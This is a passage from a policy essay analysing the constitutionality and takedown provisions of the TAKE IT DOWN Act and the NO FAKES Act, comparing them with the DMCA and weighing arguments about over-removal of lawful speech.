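The comparison does hold for fakes of adults in one respect. Much of the government's power over sexual images comes from its interest in protecting children, and *Ashcroft* shows that courts will not extend that interest to pictures without a child in them. The government therefore needs a different justification for banning fake nudes of adults.

Kauer also cites *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, about a law meant to keep minors away from online pornography, and says the Supreme Court found in 2002 that it would restrict adults. The 2002 decision mostly favored the government, holding that the law's reliance on community standards did not by itself make it overbroad. In 2004 the Court kept the law blocked, largely because parents could install filters instead. Filters would not help a girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her, since blocking the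 image on her own phone would not stop them from sharing it.

### The constitutional defense

The fullest defense of the Act is a memorandum that House committee members received the day before their vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned it from Slade Bond, a lawyer who had served in the Justice Department under President Biden. In the memorandum, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bond (2025) first argues that the banned images are unprotected speech because they are child sexual abuse material, part of another crime, or obscene.

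This is the weaker half of the memorandum. The claim that the pictures are part of a crime relies partly on state laws that forbid publishing them, but a picture can't lose constitutional protection merely because a legislature has banned it. To support the claim that the pictures are obscene, the memorandum cites a survey in which 73 percent of participants said they would go to the authorities if someone close to them became a victim of deepfake pornography. The survey is good evidence that people consider the practice harmful, but it doesn't make an ordinary nude legally obscene.

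In the other half, Bond argues that the Act would survive strict scrutiny, citing the elements of the crime to show that it is narrow. In the shorter version that Tech Policy Press published, he adds that prosecutors must prove those elements beyond a reasonable doubt.

The memorandum omits some of the best evidence for its position. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld state bans on publishing intimate images without consent, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most applied strict scrutiny. (The Texas ruling is not binding precedent.) Like the federal Act, these laws cover only images of identifiable people, require a guilty state of mind and make exceptions for matters of public concern or for people who had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

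Those rulings concerned real pictures, and a judge can uphold a ban on leaking a woman's private photos because the leak exposes something she kept to herself. Since a fake doesn't reveal anything she did, the government would have to defend a ban on fakes by pointing to the humiliation and harassment they cause and to viewers' inability to tell them from real photos. Those reasons are probably strong enough, but no state high court on that list has had to decide the question.

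The Act's failure to define "knowingly" is a bigger problem for the defense. Suppose a man reposts a nude picture of a stranger, believing that she is a professional model who agreed to it. If the picture is a fake and it harms her, it is unclear from the text whether his mistake would protect him from conviction. Bond treats it as an advantage that prosecutors may not have to prove he knew she had not consented. The Supreme Court has usually read "knowingly" to cover the facts that make conduct criminal. That reading would protect him, and Congress should have written it into the Act.

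Even so, the criminal ban has few determined opponents. The 2025 letter to the Senate, as quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, called the ban's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern "appropriate". The letter criticized the takedown system instead. Greeno also thinks the exceptions protect individual speakers well enough, and that the risk of overbreadth lies in the duties of platforms.

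### Is existing law enough?

The sexualized pictures that X users made with Grok in the winter of 2025–26 led some people to call for new laws. FIRE's *Did Grok break the law?* replied that existing law prohibits much of this. Federal law bans sexual abuse material involving actual children, whether a camera or an AI system produced it, and it bans distributing obscenity. People depicted may also be able to sue for defamation, invasion of privacy, infliction of emotional distress or misuse of their likeness.

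The article never mentions the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had been law for months and is the federal crime that most directly covers a published nude fake of an adult. This is a strange omission in a piece about whether the law already prohibits such pictures. Including the Act would make FIRE's claim much stronger, but FIRE would then be relying on a statute that an article on its own site calls a threat to free speech. (The Act would not cover everything Grok produced. A fake of a woman in a bikini is generally outside it, and so is a nude fake that its maker never publishes.)

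Without the Act, the law has gaps. In April 2025 only 30 states had laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, and penalties and enforcement varied. The 2022 federal law lets people sue over intimate images but does not specify whether that includes fakes. A lawsuit also costs money and takes time, and the victim may not know whom to sue. FIRE's list of remedies would have done little for a woman who found a single fake nude of herself on an anonymous account.

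Existing law also fit the Aledo case poorly. The boy's offense was distributing harmful material to a minor. Under that offense, the victims are the students who received the pictures, and it would not have applied if he had sent them only to adults. After boys made similar fakes at Westfield High School in New Jersey, the school district wrote an AI policy and amended its bullying rules to mention AI, which suggests that it found the old rules inadequate. Kauer, however, says the school's response shows that new AI policies are redundant.

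FIRE's argument is strongest for offenders like Strahler, whose threats and stalking were already serious crimes, and weakest for someone who posts a single fake nude of an adult co-worker in a state without a deepfake law. The Act covers that case, but it may do less about teenagers than its supporters expected. McAdams told the Senate that it would hold "even minors accountable with jail time", yet federal law generally leaves offenders under 18 to state juvenile courts. The Act's deadline for Snapchat to remove the pictures would probably have helped Berry and her friends more than its criminal penalties.

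## Removal on notice under the two measures

Both measures use notice and takedown, which requires a platform to remove material after receiving a complaint, without waiting for a court to rule. Congress created this system for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA).

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second YouTube video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music complained, and YouTube removed it. The DMCA shields platforms from paying for their users' infringements, but only if they act quickly on complaints. Lenz then sent a counter-notice, a reply asking YouTube to restore the video. To keep its protection against claims by the user, a platform that receives a counter-notice must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. YouTube restored Lenz's video after about six weeks.

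She also sued Universal for sending a false notice. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they complain. It added that an owner who sincerely believes the use is unlawful isn't liable, even if that belief is unreasonable.

### The rules compared

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules have applied to platforms since May 19, 2026. The NO FAKES Act rules described below come from the version that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2026.

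| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Copyright owner or agent | The person shown, or someone with authority to act for that person | The person shown, heirs, license holders, parents of minors, some record companies, and agents |
| What the complainant must state | A good-faith belief that the use is unlawful; agents swear to their authority | A good-faith belief that the image is not consensual | A good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that the speech exceptions do not apply; agents swear to their authority |
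| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | As soon as "technologically and practically feasible" |
| Other copies | No duty to search | Reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies" | On sites mostly for user uploads, and for songs on some music services, removal of later uploads that match |
| Reply by the person who posted | Counter-notice | None | Notarized counter-notice |
| Cost of a knowingly false notice | Damages and legal fees | None in the Act | $25,000, or damages plus legal fees if greater |
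| Protection for removing material | Yes, if the platform honors counter-notices | Yes, if unlawful publication "is apparent" | No liability for the replica, but no express shield against the user's claims |
| Who enforces | Copyright owners, in court | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Right holders, in court |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has the only fixed deadline and the fewest safeguards. A platform does not have to tell a user that someone complained about a picture or hear the user's side. Jess Miers, a law professor writing on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that requesters do not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury and that the Act does not punish people who falsely claim to act for someone else. For example, an abusive ex-husband could pose as a woman's representative and ask a site to delete nude self-portraits she posted, though other laws might punish him.

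The TAKE IT DOWN Act is unclear about whether platforms must search for copies. It covers "known" copies, which suggests those a platform has already found, but the FTC tells businesses that they "must find and remove" duplicates. The FTC also recommends hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, though the Act does not require it. Hashing turns a file into a short code that software can use to recognize the same file later.

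The NO FAKES Act requires platforms to block later uploads only if they match the "digital fingerprint" of the specific file in the complaint and users upload them after the platform has processed the complaint. A new video using the same cloned voice would need a new complaint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the duty more broadly than the text does, as filtering out all current and future content containing the replica. Even under the narrower text, a blogger who reposts the identical clip to debunk it could lose the post, because file-matching software can't detect why someone posted it.

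### Pictures of public concern

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban has limits, such as those for matters of public concern and medical education, that its removal rules lack. In a letter quoted by Reason, a coalition made this complaint to senators before the bill passed, and the complaint is correct.

Anthony Weiner was a New York congressman who sent women sexual pictures of himself. If a politician denies doing this, a woman who received such a picture may need to show it to prove that he is lying. Goldman calls this the "Anthony Weiner problem." He raised it about the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban, but prosecutors would have to prove that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The removal rules threaten her more, because the politician could send a request that meets every requirement of the Act.

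EFF goes further and warns that the removal rules cover a much broader category of images and that people could use them against pictures with no sexual content. The first claim is only partly right. The criminal and removal parts of the Act use the same definition of an intimate depiction, so a request about a fully clothed picture is normally invalid. But the removal part omits the requirement that a fake look real, so a politician might be able to demand the removal of an obviously fake nude caricature even though nobody could lawfully be jailed for posting it.

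In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the TAKE IT DOWN Act and said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," because nobody gets treated worse online than he does. EFF took this as a plan to remove criticism and pointed to a deepfake of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet that was shown on monitors at a federal housing agency. That video contains no nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a platform could lawfully refuse to remove it. The remark may also have been a joke. But Trump chose the chairman of the FTC, which decides whether to penalize platforms, and a small website might not want to refuse a request from him even if it thought the law allowed it to.

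### Does a platform have to restore a lawful replica?

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act often answer the free-speech objection by pointing to its counter-notice procedure. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn says the procedure will "better protect Americans' free speech rights". Donaldson writes that if no lawsuit follows within 14 days, "the content is restored". The Cato Institute says a platform may restore the content but does not have to.

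Cato is right, because the NO FAKES Act's rules on restoration apply only to a platform that receives a valid counter-notice and "opts to replace" the material. A platform that ignores every counter-notice is still protected from suits over the replicas it removed. The DMCA, by contrast, gives platforms a legal reason to put the material back.

The 14 days are also a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. Suppose a senator's campaign complains about a parody ten days before an election. If the platform removes the parody, it can't restore it before the vote without risking its legal protection. If the senator sues, the platform must take the parody down again, even though no judge has considered whether it is lawful.

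The procedure is also much more demanding for the person who posted the material than for the person who complained. A complainant can sign electronically, but the user must sign on paper in front of a notary, swear to the claim under penalty of perjury, agree to federal jurisdiction and supply an address and telephone number, which the complainant will receive if the platform decides to restore the post. A knowingly false counter-notice costs the user at least $25,000, while the minimum damages for an individual who posts an unlawful replica are $5,000. An amateur comedian who is unsure whether a judge would call the video satire may decide that it is safer not to contest the removal.

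The penalty for false complaints is stronger than the DMCA's, which has no minimum sum. Failing to consider the speech exceptions in good faith also counts as a knowing misrepresentation. That should deter companies that send complaints in bulk without looking at each video, but it would not deter a politician who looks at a parody and sincerely but wrongly concludes that it isn't one.

### Why a platform might delete lawful speech

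FIRE predicts that under the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, platforms will "delete first and ask questions never". It calls the result a "digital heckler's veto whereby one complaint can erase lawful speech". In First Amendment law, a heckler's veto occurs when officials silence a speaker because the audience objects. The comparison is loose because the bill gives strangers in the audience no right to complain, but it makes sense if platforms do not check complaints. Kauer similarly warns that under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms may censor harmless pictures to avoid penalties or in response to bad-faith reports, which the law does not address. Kauer's article quotes EFF for its comparison with copyright law.

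EFF, the Cato Institute and TechFreedom give fuller versions of the argument. It starts from the claim that a platform risks a penalty if it keeps disputed material up, which is true under both measures if the complaint turns out to be valid.

Removing the material, by contrast, costs the platform little. Most platforms' terms of service let them delete almost anything, so the user will rarely have a claim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act adds protection for good-faith removals. (The protection requires facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent", so a site that deletes everything unseen might not qualify. It would seldom need to.)

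Checking complaints also costs money. EFF argues that small sites can't investigate within 48 hours, and Cato argues that reviewers would struggle even to tell which clips are fake. A platform that considers only its own costs will therefore remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum civil penalty of $53,088 per violation could give platforms a strong incentive to remove posts on request. If a platform refuses a request, and there is a 2 percent chance that the request was valid and the FTC will penalize the refusal, the expected cost is 0.02 × $53,088, or about $1,062. Few individual posts are worth that much to a platform. If a post were worth one dollar, refusing would make financial sense only if the chance of a penalty were below about 1 in 53,000.

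This example leaves out several things that make refusal safer. The FTC would have to choose that case out of many and prove that the platform failed to "reasonably comply". To collect a civil penalty, it would generally also have to prove that the platform knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule. A court could set a lower amount. The chance of a penalty also falls to almost nothing once an employee reviews the picture and sees that it shows a man in a suit.

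The example also leaves out the users a platform would lose by deleting too much, since people will not stay on a site where any enemy can get their posts erased. On the other hand, it omits the legal fees of a dispute with the FTC, which could exceed the penalty.

FTC guidance on the TAKE IT DOWN Act advises platforms to tell a requester that they removed the content "or if not, why", so the agency evidently expects some refusals. This weakens the claim that platforms have to obey every request. But the Act doesn't protect a platform that refuses a request because it honestly but mistakenly believes the request is invalid. Congress could reduce over-removal by adding that protection.

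### Damages under the NO FAKES Act

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, though the users themselves can still be sued. The protection does not cover intellectual property claims, and the NO FAKES Act classifies its new right as intellectual property. A platform that ignored a valid complaint about a cloned voice would therefore have no Section 230 defense. Cato argues that this revives the incentive to over-remove that Section 230 was meant to eliminate.

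A platform that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing an unlawful replica. One that did not would owe $5,000 for every unauthorized display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. If each viewing counts as a display, a video would reach the maximum after 150 views. The right holder could instead recover actual losses and the platform's profits if those were higher, and a court could add punitive damages for willful violations.

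With the same 2 percent chance of losing, the expected cost of refusing a complaint would be $500 at the $25,000 figure and $15,000 at the $750,000 figure. Critics tend to emphasize the higher figure. Cato repeats an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that about 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. But 1,300 × $750,000 is $975 million, and the estimate assumes that every upload is a separate work and that the service made no good-faith effort. A platform with a working complaint system should normally face the $25,000 figure, although the bill leaves open whether refusing a complaint on principle could count as a lack of good faith.

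One clause of the NO FAKES Act limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. This limit doesn't cover a platform that knew a video was a replica but reasonably believed it was parody or news. The omission is odd because moderators will most need room for honest mistakes when they judge parody.

TechFreedom adds that many people who lose their posts will assume the removal proves they broke the law, and will avoid similar speech in future. It was criticizing an earlier draft that left users with no remedy except a lawsuit. The counter-notice partly answers that criticism, but users are in much the same position as before if the platform chooses not to restore their posts.

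### Identifying anonymous users

The NO FAKES Act would also let a right holder use a subpoena to identify someone who posted a replica anonymously. The right holder would file a copy of the complaint with a federal court clerk, along with a proposed subpoena and a sworn statement that the purpose is to identify the alleged violator and protect the right. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena, and the platform would have to hand over the identifying information it has. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not provide for such a subpoena.

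Courts usually demand more before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Cato notes that their tests involve high standards of evidence, a weighing of free-expression interests, or both. Under the NO FAKES Act, if a local critic posted an AI-made parody of a sheriff, the sheriff could obtain the critic's name without first persuading a judge that the parody was unlawful.

Cato overstates the problem when it says that such critics would have "no opportunity to defend themselves". The DMCA has a similar subpoena rule, and in 2022 a federal judge in California quashed a subpoena aimed at an anonymous Twitter account that had mocked a private-equity billionaire. But Twitter had fought the request. Users of a small forum can't count on it to do the same, and the bill does not require anyone to warn them before the platform discloses their names. The subpoena rule seems harder to justify than the takedown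 system, since a judge could review the evidence while the disputed video was already offline.

### Speed for victims

The best reply to the critics is that delay can make a remedy useless. Elliston Berry's fake nudes stayed on Snapchat for more than eight months while her mother asked the company to remove them. Giving the boy who posted them two weeks to respond before removal would have let the pictures spread through the school. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* argues that because the Act's removal system resembles copyright law, "we already know it works!"

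The copyright system removes material quickly, but it also lets users file a counter-notice and penalizes false complaints. Congress could have included both safeguards in the TAKE IT DOWN Act without slowing the first removal, because a user could reply after the picture came down and the platform could restore it if the complaint proved false. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of intimate-image abuse, had reservations about the bill.

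Defenders can also point out that intimate images are easier to recognize than parody. A moderator can usually see within seconds whether a picture shows nudity, while deciding whether a fake speech is satire may require a lawyer. This is a good reason to accept faster removal for intimate images than for other replicas. Consent is harder to judge, though, because an adult performer's commercial video and a leaked private one may look the same.

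Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, makes a similar distinction. It cautioned that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could threaten privacy and free speech, but it calls the NO FAKES Act's broader removal system unnecessary and dangerous now that targeted laws exist. That seems right for political speech, but it is less persuasive for a singer whose cloned voice competes with her own records, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not help her.

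### The evidence so far

Critics rely heavily on experience with copyright. The Cato Institute reports that studies have found between 5 and 70 percent of DMCA notices to be false or improper, and that many companies remove material without assessing it. The range is too wide to support a forecast. Naming the wrong file is a different error from overlooking a lawful quotation, and Cato gives one range for all the studies without explaining how each defined an improper notice or chose its sample. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that false complaints will be negligible.

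Cato also cites Google data suggesting that about half of requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to hide some results about them, are improper. This is evidence that people misuse removal systems, but also evidence against the prediction that platforms will delete everything, because Google arrives at such figures by reviewing requests and refusing many of them. A forum run by volunteers probably can't afford to review requests as Google does.

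There is little evidence about the TAKE IT DOWN Act itself. Shortly before the platform rules took effect, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On May 20, 2026, the FTC warned twelve "nudify" services, which make fake nudes from ordinary photos, that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC wrote that its letter was not "a formal determination" that a company had broken the law.

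The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security have seized two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes, according to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. Those seizures provide little evidence about over-removal, because hosting such images was the sites' business. In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency does not appear to have announced a case against a platform under the removal rules.

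The FTC's announcements contain no figures on how many requests platforms receive, how many they refuse or how many lawful pictures they remove, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish these figures. Wrongful removals will be especially hard to count, because a user whose picture disappears may never learn that someone requested its removal under the Act. A court could test the rules, but probably only if a platform refused a request and risked a penalty, and most platforms will find it cheaper to delete the picture.
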